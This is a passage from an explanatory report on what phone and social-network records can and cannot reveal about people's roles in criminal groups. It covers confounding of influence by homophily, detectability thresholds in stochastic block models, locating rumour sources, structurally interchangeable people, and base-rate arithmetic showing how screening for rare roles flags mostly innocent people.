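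VanderWeele, Ogburn and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2012), in *Why and When "Flawed" Social Network Analyses Still Yield Valid Tests of no Contagion*, argued that a test of whether influence is zero can be valid despite this objection. Such a test only needs the equations to be sound when influence is zero. If researchers use the friend's state from one period further back, the contradiction disappears when influence is zero, and so does the related problem that linked people are not independent observations. The estimate of how strong influence is may still be invalid. Christakis and Fowler had reported similar results from a version of their analysis that did this.

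This answers Lyons's objection better than it answers Shalizi and Thomas's. VanderWeele and An explain that the test is valid only if the researchers have adequately controlled for homophily and shared surroundings. The table of 1,000 pairs already uses the contact's earlier behaviour, yet a test on it would reject "no influence" in the background world, where there is no influence. In a published *Comment* on the paper, Shalizi (2012) called it a useful corrective to some of Lyons's more extreme statements but thought it went too far in places.

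Shalizi and Thomas propose a test that avoids selecting on ties. The researcher randomly splits everyone into two halves and checks whether the earlier behaviour of one half helps to predict the later behaviour of the other, after allowing for the second half's own past. The predictive effect, averaged over many random splits, should differ from zero only if there is influence. The test ignores the network, so it may need an impractical amount of data to detect influence. It also fails if one person's hidden traits affect another person directly rather than through behaviour.

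They also discuss a 2008 study of widowhood by Felix Elwert and Christakis, which compared wives with ex-wives. The idea is to find a former contact who resembles the person as much as a current contact does but can no longer influence them. Any association between the person's behaviour and the former contact's measures homophily, and any extra association with the current contact's behaviour is presumably influence. Police could try this by comparing a suspect's active contacts with former contacts who have been out of touch for years. They would have to assume that the former contacts resemble the suspect as much as the active ones do, which is doubtful if people drift apart because they differ.

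### Recovering the hidden trait from the ties

If hidden traits shape the network, the network contains information about them. People in the same tightly knit cluster probably have similar traits, so a researcher could estimate each person's position in the network and control for it. Edward McFowland and Shalizi developed this idea in a 2023 paper. Hayes and Levin (2026) report in *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* that McFowland and Shalizi proved that ordinary regression with this control can recover the effect of influence as the network grows, when data cover several points in time.

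This is consistent with the original proof because it adds the assumptions that ties form as the model supposes and that the estimated positions capture everything that affects both ties and behaviour. Shalizi and Thomas had warned that controlling for clusters would not generally remove the confounding, and that assuming the wrong kind of cluster could make it worse. In the background world, the method would work if people from the port formed a recognisable cluster. It could not work with the 1,000 separate pairs, because one tie per person gives almost no information about anyone's position.

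Hayes and Levin point out that McFowland and Shalizi's method and several related ones also assume an accurate record of the network. Their own model allows for errors in it:

outcome of *i* = constant + effect of recorded traits + effect of hidden position + *β* × average outcome of *i*'s contacts + random error

The number *β* measures influence. One method estimates it by averaging over everyone, not just the contacts on record, and weighting each person by the estimated chance of a tie with *i*. In large networks, this provably yields the same *β* as the true ties would. A few wrong or missing ties therefore change the estimate little, because it depends on the overall pattern of ties.

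The proof assumes that the errors in different ties are independent and that the network is fairly dense. Hayes and Levin's simulations suggest that the approach can also work when ties are missing, if the estimation method suits how they went missing. They believe it cannot work with surveys that cap the number of friends a person may name. Wiretaps pose a similar problem because their errors come in blocks and depend on whom the police already suspected. The average behaviour of a person's contacts can also become almost entirely predictable from position and recorded traits, and then the data cannot provide a usable estimate of *β* even though it is identifiable in principle.

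Another option is to assume that the researcher has recorded every trait that matters. Liu (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data with Confounded Social Links*, bases a method on this assumption but acknowledges that it is a strong one for social ties. The paper's example comes from 16 Ugandan villages where residents could contact officials through a text-message service. Village leaders had nearly twice as many ties as other residents, so comparing people with many contacts to people with few would partly compare leaders with everyone else. Liu also estimates hidden positions from the ties in this example, but gives only an informal argument that this works in large groups.

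### Limits on how much homophily can explain

A more cautious approach is to look for a lower limit on the influence instead of an exact figure. Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012), in *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies*, derive limits that hold whatever the hidden traits are. Their method usually needs a sequence of actions by both people over several time steps, since some sequences are hard to explain by hidden traits alone. The 1,000 pairs have too few steps for this, and the background world explains them perfectly without any influence.

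With shorter records, the researcher has to say how strong a hidden trait could plausibly be. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, turns such a judgement into a limit on influence. The method starts with the observed risk ratio, which is the risk among people whose contact has already acted divided by the risk among people whose contact has not. In the 1,000 pairs this is 30% / 7.5%, or 4. Clark then divides it by a bias factor:

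risk ratio due to influence ≥ observed risk ratio / bias factor

bias factor = *B*(*a*₁, *b*₁) × *B*(*a*₀, *b*₀), where *B*(*a*, *b*) = *ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

The subscript 1 refers to pairs whose contact has acted and 0 to pairs whose contact has not. Each *a* is the highest risk for any hidden type of pair divided by the lowest. *b*₁ is the most that any type is over-represented among pairs whose contact has acted, compared with all linked pairs. *b*₀ is the most that any type is over-represented among all linked pairs, compared with pairs whose contact has not acted.

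In the background world, people without the port background have practically no risk, so *a* is enormous and *B* equals *b*. People from the port make up 100% of the pairs with a carrying contact and 40% of all pairs, so *b*₁ is 2.5. They make up 25% of the pairs without a carrying contact, so *b*₀ is 40% / 25%, or 1.6. The bias factor is 2.5 × 1.6 = 4. Dividing the observed risk ratio of 4 by this factor leaves a risk ratio of 1, so the table can be explained without any influence.

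Now suppose the police have good reason to think that no hidden trait more than doubles the risk, and that none is over-represented by a factor of more than 1.5. Each *B* is then 1.2, the bias factor is 1.44, and the risk ratio due to influence is at least 2.8. The same phone records now lead to a different conclusion because the police have put different limits on the hidden trait. Those limits have to come from knowledge outside the records.

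Clark's real example is the US House of Representatives' votes on the 2008 bank bailout. The House rejected the bill by 228 votes to 205 on 29 September and passed an amended version by 263 to 171 four days later, after 58 members had switched from no to yes. Clark counted two members as linked if one had cosponsored the other's bill, leaving out ceremonial bills and those with ten or more cosponsors. Among members who first voted no, 27.3% of those linked to a yes-voter later voted yes, compared with 23.7% of those linked to a no-voter. (These percentages count pairs of members and adjust for party.)

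A colleague's vote may have changed minds, or members who work together may already have had similar views and voters. Clark used political party to gauge how strong a hidden trait might be.

| Assumed strength of the hidden trait | Bias factor | Risk ratio after dividing | Lower 95% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden trait | 1 | 1.155 | 1.039 |
| Mild (a quarter as strong as party) | 1.021 | 1.131 | 1.018 |
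| Moderate (half as strong) | 1.071 | 1.079 | 0.971 |
| Strong (as strong as party) | 1.219 | 0.947 | 0.852 |

The finding holds under mild latent homophily, because even the lower confidence limit of the risk ratio stays above 1. Under moderate homophily, the risk ratio is still above 1 but the lower limit is not, so chance and homophily together could explain the result. Clark thinks a hidden trait as strong as party is very unlikely once party is accounted for, but considers both the mild and moderate cases reasonable. The evidence for influence therefore depends on which of these two plausible assumptions is used. Clark also notes that a formal analysis should not set the yardstick using the votes under study, and does so here only as a demonstration.

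The correction that protects against false findings also makes the test miss real influence. In Clark's simulations with a strong hidden trait, the uncorrected test found influence in 32% of cases where there was none. Dividing by the bias factor cut this false-positive rate to zero, but the corrected test then detected real influence only 2% of the time. With a moderate trait, it detected real influence 29% of the time.

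Even a positive result applies only to people who chose to form ties. If an investigator finds that couriers influence their friends, it does not follow that they would influence strangers. Clark also tried to estimate what would happen if any two members were put in contact, but could not establish an effect even under mild homophily.

### What this means for a person's role

An analyst can predict a role without knowing why linked people are alike. Suppose that, among the 1,000 pairs, the police flag each person whose contact carried drugs. They flag 200 people, of whom 60 start carrying drugs themselves. Precision is 30%, recall is 50% and the false positive rate is 16% in both the recruitment world and the background world. These rates would also hold for new pairs from the same population, as long as ties and roles keep forming in the same way. Shalizi and Thomas's proof does not rule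 out prediction, though prediction has other limits.

The two worlds give different answers to other questions that investigators ask.

| Question | Recruitment world | Background world |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the 60 starters with a carrying contact started because of that contact? | 45 | 0 |
| How many people start if the police stop all 200 carrying contacts before they can recruit? | 75 | 120 |
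| In a city where friendships ignore background, what share of people with a carrying contact start? | 30% | 12% |
| In that city, what share of people without a carrying contact start? | 7.5% | 12% |

A claim that a particular person was recruited needs evidence beyond the network. Even in the recruitment world, 15 of the 60 starters with a carrying contact would have started anyway, and nothing in the records distinguishes them from the other 45. A message offering work would be much better evidence. Whether the starter was recruited can matter a great deal to both people, because the contact may be accused of recruiting and the starter may want to argue that someone drew them in.

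The records also cannot support a forecast of what removing someone will do. Stopping the 200 contacts ends their own carrying in both worlds, but it prevents 45 people from starting to carry only in the recruitment world. Police make this kind of forecast when they use a network to choose whose arrest would most disrupt a group, and a program's accuracy in predicting roles does not show whether the forecast is right.

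Better evidence comes from cases where something other than a person's own choices changes their contacts or their contacts' behaviour. VanderWeele and An describe a study by Michael Kremer and Dan Levy at a university that assigned roommates at random. Students' drinking was associated with how much their roommates had drunk before they arrived. Neither homophily nor a shared dormitory can explain this, because the students did not choose their roommates and the earlier drinking happened before they met.

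Police cannot assign friends at random, but chance events sometimes provide a similar test of influence. After an earthquake in southern Italy in 1980, some young men became exempt from military service. School graduation rates rose by about two percentage points, both for these men and for young women, who had never been subject to the draft. The researchers concluded that the men had influenced the women. VanderWeele and An caution that the earthquake may also have changed local jobs or brought in relief money that kept women in school. Arrests that happen for unrelated reasons could provide similar evidence about criminal groups, but researchers would again need to check what else changed.

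A program trained on the original 1,000 pairs can fail in another population for a different reason. If the background explanation is right, then in the city where friendships ignore background, people with a carrying contact are no more likely to start carrying than anyone else. The program would still flag them, and its precision would fall from 30% to the base rate of 12%. If the recruitment explanation is right, the program would work as before. The original records cannot show which will happen.

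Even if the effect is the same in both places, analysts can be too confident about its size. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* explains that linked people provide partly redundant information, so a network of *n* people provides less information than *n* independent observations. Suppose 1,000 people belong to separate groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two members of a group. For estimating an average, they provide as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 270, independent people. An analyst who treats them as 1,000 independent people will report a margin of error about half as wide as it should be.

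## How much a network can reveal about hidden labels

Missing and false ties make roles harder to infer, but perfect records would not remove the difficulty. Mathematicians have worked out how much a complete and correct list of who is in contact with whom could reveal about a hidden label, such as membership of a group, and in some cases it would reveal nothing.

### Two hidden groups

Proving an exact limit requires an exact description of how ties form, so the proofs concern artificial networks. Most use the stochastic block model, which generates random networks with hidden groups. In the simplest version, a coin flip puts each of *n* people in one of two groups. Any two people then have a tie with probability *a*/*n* if they are in the same group and *b*/*n* if they are in different groups. An analyst who sees only the ties tries to work out who is in which group.

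Each group has about *n*/2 members, so a person has on average *a*/2 ties within their own group and *b*/2 to the other. The average total, *d* = (*a* + *b*)/2, does not depend on the size of the network. Mossel, Neeman and Sly (2012) point out in *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model* that many large real networks also have few ties per person. One LinkedIn dataset had about seven million people and 30 million ties, an average of fewer than nine ties per person.

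The analyst can do better than chance only if:

(*a* − *b*)² > 2(*a* + *b*)

This boundary is called the detectability threshold, or the Kesten–Stigum threshold. Aurelien Decelle and colleagues predicted it in 2011 using ideas from statistical physics. The 2012 paper proved that no method, however slow, can beat chance below it. *A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture* (Mossel, Neeman and Sly, 2013) then gave an efficient method that beats chance above it, and Laurent Massoulié independently did the same. A method beats chance if it labels more than half of the people correctly, by a margin that does not vanish as the network grows.

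| *a* | *b* | Average ties | Ties within a group | (*a* − *b*)² | 2(*a* + *b*) | Can anyone beat chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 5 | 80% | 36 | 20 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 70% | 16 | 20 | No |
| 14 | 6 | 10 | 70% | 64 | 40 | Yes |

When *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, 70% of ties join people from the same group, but even an analyst with unlimited computing power could not identify the groups better than by flipping coins. Doubling the number of ties while keeping 70% of them inside the groups makes it possible to do better than chance.

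For the condition to hold, the share of ties within a group must exceed ½ + 1/(2√*d*), where *d* is the average number of ties per person. This threshold is 85% if people average two ties, 72% for five, 66% for ten and 55% for a hundred. *Contiguity and non-reconstruction results for planted partition models* (2016) proves that success is also impossible below this threshold when the average number of ties grows with the network.

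Heimlicher, Lelarge and Massoulié (2012) observe in *Community Detection in the Labelled Stochastic Block Model* that the threshold also indicates how much missing data an analyst can tolerate. Losing ties at random lowers *d* without changing the share of ties within groups. The network with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2 falls below the threshold once about 45% of its ties are missing.

### Why a 70% majority is not enough

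When *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, a person has on average two more contacts in their own group than in the other. But the number of contacts varies by chance, typically by about √*d* = √5, or 2.2. Moore (2017) explains in *The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection* that the expected difference must be at least about as large as these fluctuations. For two groups, the threshold is exactly where (*a* − *b*)/2 equals √*d*.

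A majority of a person's contacts would still be good evidence if the analyst knew which groups those contacts were in. Their groups are hidden too, so the analyst has to infer them from the contacts' own contacts, and so on outwards. Moore shows what happens over such distances by imagining black and white rabbits. Each young rabbit inherits its parent's colour with probability λ and otherwise gets a random colour. A tie in the block model works the same way, with:

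λ = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)

For *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, λ is 0.4. Ties behave as if 40% always led to a contact in the person's own group and the other 60% led to a contact whose group was random. Half of those random contacts share the person's group by chance, so 70% of all ties connect people in the same group.

About *d*^*h* people are *h* hops away from the starting person, and about (*dλ*)^*h* of them are connected to that person by an unbroken chain of copying. The rest have random labels, and by chance one group will outnumber the other among them by roughly √(*d*^*h*). If each person has five ties, nearly ten million people are ten hops away, and the chance imbalance is about 3,100. When λ is 0.6 (*a* = 8, *b* = 2), about 59,000 people have an unbroken chain, far more than the imbalance. When λ is 0.4, only about 1,000 do, which is less than the imbalance. The number of copied labels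 outgrows the imbalance only if *dλ*² exceeds 1, which is another form of the same threshold.

Mossel and his colleagues proved in 2012 that, below the threshold, no test can reliably distinguish a network with hidden groups from a purely random one with the same average number of ties, and that nobody can accurately estimate *a* and *b*. The number of triangles (sets of three people who are all in contact with each other) gives only a slight hint. By Moore's formula, a random network with five ties per person has about 20.8 triangles on average, whatever its size, while the network with *a* = 7 and *b* = 3 has about 22.2. Either count typically varies by four or five, so the triangle count of a single network is weak evidence of groups.

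A program that searches a network for groups will find some even when none exist. Moore gives the example of a random network with 300 ties and no groups. A simple search divided it into two equal groups with only 38 ties between them. A second search found a division with only 36, but the two divisions disagreed about who belonged together about as often as coin flips would. An analyst who ran the search only once could have mistaken the result for evidence of two gangs.

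Simple methods fail on some networks where the best methods beat chance. Ver Steeg, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *Phase Transitions in Community Detection*, analysed a program that repeatedly gives each person the majority label among their contacts and breaks draws at random. If each person has five ties, their formula implies that about 79% of ties must lie within groups before this program beats chance, compared with 72% for the best methods. More elaborate programs cannot get past the threshold either. Ghandali (2026), in *Slow Beats Fast at the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, explains that standard graph neural networks stop at the threshold because they gather information from a limited number of hops. Ghandali's simulations, on networks of up to 300,000 people, also show that the change at the threshold is gradual in small networks and sharper in large ones, so in a real investigation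 the threshold is better treated as a rough guide than as an exact cut-off.

### What known labels add

Even well above the threshold, ties alone don't show which group is which. A program may correctly divide a city into two groups without showing which one traffics drugs. *Global and Local Information in Clustering Labeled Block Models* (Kanade, Mossel and Schramm, 2018) shows that a small share of known labels is enough to tell which group is which.

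The 2012 proof shows that, below the threshold, if the analyst learns one person's group (a single seed), the chance that another randomly chosen person belongs to it still tends to 50%. Kanade and colleagues proved that, with two groups, having more seeds doesn't help either if their share of the population shrinks towards zero.

When a fixed share of people are seeds, meaning their labels are known, everyone has some seeds within a few hops, so the signal has less distance over which to fade. Zhang, Moore and Zdeborová (2014), in *Phase transitions in semisupervised clustering of sparse networks*, found that with two groups, any fixed share of seeds removes the sharp threshold, and accuracy improves smoothly as the groups become more distinct. *Semi-Supervised Community Detection via Quasi-Stationary Distributions* (2024) likewise reports that even an arbitrarily small fixed share improves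 the best achievable result.

The improvement can be modest. Suppose the police know the groups of 5% of people in the network with *a* = 7 and *b* = 3. About 78% of the others have no seed among their contacts. A rule that follows the majority of a person's labelled contacts, and guesses when there is no majority, would be right about 54% of the time. Using seeds further away would help, but even if the police knew everyone's group except one person's, their best guess about that person would be right only about 81% of the time, because some people happen to have most of their contacts in the other group. With *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, that figure is 91%.

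With *q* equal groups, the threshold is still *dλ*² = 1, where *d* = (*a* + (*q* − 1)*b*)/*q* is the average number of ties and λ = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + (*q* − 1)*b*). *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) states the conjecture that, when people favour their own group, this is the limit for every method with up to four groups. With five or more, some networks below the threshold contain enough information to detect the groups, but the only known way to extract it is to search an astronomical number of possible divisions. Ghandali reports a proof that a large class of fast methods fails there.

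Seeds can make a fast method work in this range, and its accuracy may rise suddenly. Zhang and colleagues simulated five groups whose members had ties only to other groups. Without seeds, their program needed an average of 16 ties per person to beat chance, whereas Moore puts the limit for an exhaustive search at 13.2. As Zhang and colleagues added seeds, accuracy stayed low and then jumped at a critical share. The jump was smaller when the critical share was larger, and it disappeared when that share reached about 6%. An investigator in this position might confirm several more identities with almost no benefit, and then find that a few more reveal most of the remaining labels.

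Knowing the type of each tie can also help. Heimlicher and colleagues studied two groups whose ties came in types, such as formal and familiar emails. They conjectured that the threshold depends on the average of λ² over all ties, with λ calculated separately for each type. If *a* = 7 and *b* = 3 again, and half of the ties within groups involve late-night calls but only a tenth of those between groups do, then late-night ties make up 38% of the total, and 92% of them are within a group. Separating late-night ties from the rest raises *d* times the average λ² from 0.8 to about 1.4, so the groups should become detectable. Heimlicher and colleagues supported the conjecture with simulations and a proof for a related model.

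### From two halves to a small cell

The equal-group model divides a city into halves, so it is a poor model of a city with a 20-person cell. It also assumes that both groups have the same average number of ties, so a person's number of contacts gives no clue to their group. In real groups, these averages may differ. *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks* (2016) notes that detection can be possible below the usual threshold when groups are of unequal size. Police therefore cannot conclude from the two-group formula that a cell is undetectable.

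*Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (2025) covers populations made up of many small groups. It proves that, when the number of groups grows with the population, no method can recover the groups if *dλ* is below 1. Here *dλ* equals (*a* − *b*)/*q*, the number of contacts a person has in their own group minus the number they have in any other single group. Recovery therefore requires members to have at least about one contact each in their own group. An exhaustive search provably works once *dλ* exceeds 14, but it would take far too long on a large network.

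The paper also proves that counting triangles reveals whether such groups exist, even when nobody can work out who is in them. For example, suppose a population has 1,000 groups and each person averages five ties, including about 0.5 within their own group. Moore's formula gives about 42 triangles for this network, compared with the 21 expected in a random one. The surplus is good evidence of hidden groups, but the triangles involve at most about 126 people and don't indicate which group anyone else belongs to.

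Seeds make such groups easier to find if enough of the groups contain them. Kanade and colleagues describe a method that gives a person a group's label when two seeds from that group are equally far from the person and connected to that person through different contacts. With enough groups, the method works even when only a small share of people are seeds, provided (*a* − *b*)/*q* is above 1. Police who know two members of one cell and nobody in the others would not meet these conditions.

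Everyone in these models belongs to some group of roughly the same size, whereas most people in a city belong to no cell. A single cell can be much easier to spot if its members are all in touch with each other. In a random network of 100,000 people with five ties each, the chance of finding a set of four people who are all in contact is less than one in ten million. But people introduce their friends to each other, as Moore notes, so real networks contain many such sets. Police who looked for a cell by searching for these sets would also find families, football teams and people who share an office.

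### When the groups are not the roles

A program that looks for groups in a network may find real ones that have nothing to do with the label the analyst wants. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, examine the common practice of testing such programs by comparing their output with a recorded attribute such as ethnicity, gender or affiliation. If the two don't match, the program may be bad, but it's also possible that the attribute is unrelated to the network's ties, that it reflects a different aspect of them, or that the network has no detectable groups.

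Peel and colleagues' main example is a university karate club with 34 members, which the anthropologist Wayne Zachary studied in the 1970s. A dispute split the club into two factions, and researchers usually treat these factions as the correct division of the club. Peel and colleagues measured how well many two-group divisions fitted the stochastic block model and found that two very different kinds fitted well. One followed the factions, and the other, which fitted better, separated leaders from followers.

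A version of the model that allows people to have different numbers of ties matches the factions better, so it is the better model by the usual test. If Zachary had recorded who the club's officers were instead of which faction each person joined, the ordinary model might have scored better, even though the club and its ties were the same.

A member's ties do not always predict which side he will join. Person number 9 had more ties to the club president's side and supported the president in the dispute, but he joined the instructor's faction. He was two weeks from his black belt exam, and joining the president's side would have meant starting again as a novice. Most programs put him in the president's faction.

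Known labels can steer a program towards the division the analyst wants. Zhang and colleagues tested their program on the karate club network and on a network of 1,222 American political blogs. With few or no known labels, it tended to separate well-connected members from poorly connected ones. With enough labels, it separated the club's factions and the liberal and conservative blogs instead. A police program could similarly separate busy phones from quiet ones until it had enough confirmed couriers to learn from.

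Peel and colleagues proved that a network alone cannot determine its true groups, because different processes with different true groups can generate the same network. McCarthy, Chen and Ebner (2019) explain this with two extreme cases in *An Exact No Free Lunch Theorem for Community Detection*. In one, every person is a separate group and a fixed rule determines each tie. In the other, everyone belongs to a single group and ties form at random. Both can produce the same ties, so nobody could tell from the ties which case was true.

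Peel and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem, under which all methods have the same average accuracy across every possible problem of this kind. McCarthy and colleagues pointed out that the original proof was slightly inexact, because the accuracy measure gave a small advantage to putting everyone in one group or each person in their own group. For a network of ten people, the discrepancy is at most about one part in 116,000. They corrected the measure and obtained an exact theorem.

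The theorem's average includes problems that nobody will ever face, so some methods can still do better than others on phone records. But it implies that a method can do well only if its assumptions fit the case. A program based on the assumption that couriers call each other will succeed where they do and fail where they communicate only through a dispatcher. Without confirmed labels or other knowledge of the group, the analyst cannot tell whether that assumption holds.

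### Finding where something started

Some roles depend on timing rather than group membership. Police may want to know who leaked a document, or who first brought a fraud into a circle of friends. Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, ask how often an analyst can identify a rumour's source knowing who has heard it and who has ties to whom, but not when each person heard it.

In their model, anyone who hears the rumour passes it along each of their ties after a random delay. For each possible source, the analyst counts the orders in which the rumour could have reached everyone, and names the person with the most. If the ties contain no loops and *N* people have heard the rumour, the count for a person is:

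*N*! / (product of the branch sizes)

Each person has one branch, which contains that person and everyone the rumour would have reached through them. In the following example, five people have a leaked document.

| Person | In contact with | Possible orders | Chance of being the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | Ada, Dan, Eva | 12 | 43% |
| Ada | Ben, Cleo | 8 | 29% |
| Dan | Cleo | 3 | 11% |
| Eva | Cleo | 3 | 11% |
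| Ben | Ada | 2 | 7% |

If Cleo is the source, her branch contains all five people, Ada's contains two and the others contain one each, so the count is 120 / (5 × 2) = 12. The percentages assume that everyone has the same number of ties, including ties to people without the document, and that everyone was equally suspect beforehand. No method can do better with this information, but naming Cleo would still be wrong more than half the time.

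The chance of identifying the source falls as the document spreads, and it approaches one quarter in a very large network without loops where everyone has three ties. Three branches lead away from the source, and the method identifies the source only if no branch contains more than half of the people reached. Each new person in a branch uses up one route for spreading and opens two more, so a branch that gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. In the long run, every way of dividing the total between the three branches is equally likely, which gives each branch a one-in-four chance of containing more than half. Only one branch can contain more than half at a time, so the three chances add up and the method misses the source three times in four.

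If people form a line, with two ties each, the chance of naming the source of a document falls toward zero as the document reaches more people. Each new recipient is equally likely to be at either end, so the best guess is the person in the middle. With 101 people, that guess is right only if the document spread to 50 people on each side, which has a probability of about 8%. With 10,001 people, the probability is 0.8%.

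Having more ties helps only a little. Shah and Zaman (2011), in *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees*, prove that the chance of identifying the source rises to about 31% as the number of ties per person increases. When each person has three ties, the method picks the *k*th person to have the document with probability *k*/2^(*k*+1), which is 25% for the source, 25% for the next person, 19% for the third and 12.5% for the fourth. The method is therefore good at finding someone who had the document early, but it is as likely to accuse the first recipient as the leaker.

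Real networks contain loops, so the calculation becomes approximate. In Shah and Zaman's simulations on several kinds of network, including the US power grid, it found the source exactly or came within a few hops. That may be close enough to find a fault in a power grid, but thousands of people can be within a few hops of a suspect.

A short list of suspects considerably improves the odds of finding a rumor's source. *Rooting out the Rumor Culprit from Suspects* (Dong, Zhang and Tan, 2013) proves that the chance of picking the right one of two suspects is at least 75% when each person has at least three ties. If the suspects form a connected cluster, the chance is at least 50%, however long the list. For *k* clustered suspects with three ties each, the chance is (*k* + 1)/(2*k*), or 55% for ten suspects, compared with 10% for a random pick.

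Other things being equal, the source is hardest to identify when the suspects are clustered in the network, because neighbouring suspects would have spread the document in similar ways. Contact chaining always produces a clustered list, since everyone on it is connected to the seed. The results also depend on the source being on the list. If the source is missing, the method always selects an innocent person.

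### People in interchangeable positions

Sometimes the ties provide no basis for choosing one person over another. In the ten-person example, Greta is Carl's customer and Hugo is his wholesaler. Each has a single tie, to Carl, so they are structural twins, meaning that swapping their names would leave the list of ties unchanged.

No method that uses ties alone can tell twins apart. Under Ghandali's formal condition for a rule that ignores names, rearranging the names in a network moves the scores with them and changes nothing else. Swapping Greta and Hugo should therefore swap their scores. But the swapped network is identical to the original, so it must also produce the original scores, which is possible only if Greta and Hugo have the same score. This applies to hop counts, centrality, guilt-by-association scoring and graph neural networks that have no other information about each person.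 A program that scores them differently must be using something else, such as row order in a file.

Twins are common in records where many people have only one tie, because people who share the same single contact are interchangeable. If a dispatcher's mother and couriers call only the dispatcher, the mother gets the same score as each courier.

People with several ties can be interchangeable too. Suppose Felix, the second courier, buys his phone credit somewhere else and so has no tie to Carl. Emil the organiser is then in contact with Anton, Dina and Felix, while Dina the journalist is in contact with Anton, Emil and her editor, Jonas. Felix's only contact is Emil, and Jonas's only contact is Dina. Swapping Emil with Dina and Felix with Jonas leaves every tie in place, so the journalist gets the same score as the organiser, and the editor gets the same score as the courier.

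Knowing that Anton is a courier doesn't help, because the swap doesn't move him. If the police know that one of the two pairs works for the group but have no evidence beyond the ties, they have a 50% chance of picking the right pair. Learning that Jonas edits a newspaper would tell them which pair it is, but they would need another source for that.

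## When the role is rare

A search for a rare role can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a city of one million people has 100 couriers, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A program flags half of the couriers, a recall of 50%, and 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 50 couriers and about 1,000 other people (999,900 × 0.1%). Only about 5% of the people it flags are couriers (50 in 1,050), which is its precision.

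Accuracy, the share of people a program labels correctly, means little when the role is rare, though people often quote it when arguing about such programs. The program in the example misses 50 couriers and wrongly flags 1,000 people, so it labels about 99.9% of the city correctly. A program that flagged nobody would label about 99.99% correctly.

Some roles are far rarer than this. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, estimates that about three people per 100 million become global jihadist terrorists in Western countries each year. In a population of 100 million, a program that caught all three and had the same 0.1% false positive rate would also flag about 100,000 other people.

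### One contact as evidence

The same arithmetic shows how much a single contact proves. Suppose that half of the city's couriers have been in contact with a known courier such as Anton, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. The contact is then 500 times likelier for a courier than for anyone else. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and it changes the odds as follows:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

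The odds that a person is a courier are the chance that they are one divided by the chance that they are not. These odds are 1 to 9,999 before the evidence and 500 to 9,999, or about 1 to 20, after it, so the probability is about 5%. This matches the precision in the first example because flagging everyone with such a contact gives a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.1%.

A contact that makes someone 500 times more likely to be a courier raises the probability from 0.01% to 5%, so about 19 in 20 people with such a contact are still not couriers. An analyst who hears "500 times more likely" may take it as near-proof, but how much the contact proves depends heavily on the base rate.

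| Base rate | Probability after one contact |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% |

This is also why good results in one setting may not carry over to another. Ahmad and Deodhar's model reached a precision of 83% on data in which 2.6% of accounts belonged to money mules. With the same error rates, its precision in the city of couriers would be below 2%.

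### Several contacts from one family

The effects of two contacts on the odds can be multiplied together only if the contacts are independent among couriers and, separately, among everyone else. This means that within each group, people with the first contact are no more likely than others to have the second. If this holds and each contact multiplies the odds by 500, the two together multiply them by 250,000, and the probability rises from 5% after one contact to 96% after both.

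Contacts from the same family or village are not independent. Suppose Anton has a brother who is also a known courier, and most people who know one of them know the other. Among people already in contact with Anton, 96% of couriers and 80% of others have also been in contact with the brother. The second contact has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 / 0.80, or 1.2. Together the two contacts have a ratio of 600, which raises the probability that someone is a courier from 5% to just under 6%.

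A shared village can also make the first contact less informative. The figure of 0.1% was an average for the whole city. If half of the people in Anton's home village have phoned him, a courier from that village can be at most twice as likely as any other villager to have done so. An analyst who applied the citywide ratio of 500 to one of these villagers would overstate the evidence at least 250 times. (The base rate in the village may be higher than in the city, but the analyst would need separate evidence for that.)

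Repeating a test raises the same problem. In 2003 a committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, criticised Total Information Awareness, a US defence research programme on detecting terrorists in large collections of records. It warned that monthly screening with a false positive rate of 0.1% could wrongly identify as many as three million Americans a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, point out that this figure assumes the program would wrongly flag mostly different people each month. It would be more likely to flag many of the same people again, so they think the annual figure could be up to ten times too high. An innocent person who was flagged therefore could not expect a second run to clear them.

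### The case against searching everyone

Jonas and Harper (2006) make the best-known argument from rarity in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*. Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Harper was a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They object to searching a whole population's records for people who fit a statistical pattern of terrorist planning.

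Their first reason is that there are too few past cases to learn a pattern from. Credit card companies can build models from thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each is planned differently. A program could look for unusual behaviour instead, but everyone is unusual in some way, and terrorists could avoid notice by acting normally.

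Their second reason is the number of false alarms. They compare the search to a medical test that detects 99% of cases of a disease but also flags 1% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, testing 300 million people finds 297,000 patients and leads to unnecessary biopsies for nearly three million healthy people. Marketers tolerate more false alarms because a wasted letter costs about a dollar. A mistaken terrorism investigation takes up investigators' time and can violate an innocent person's civil liberties.

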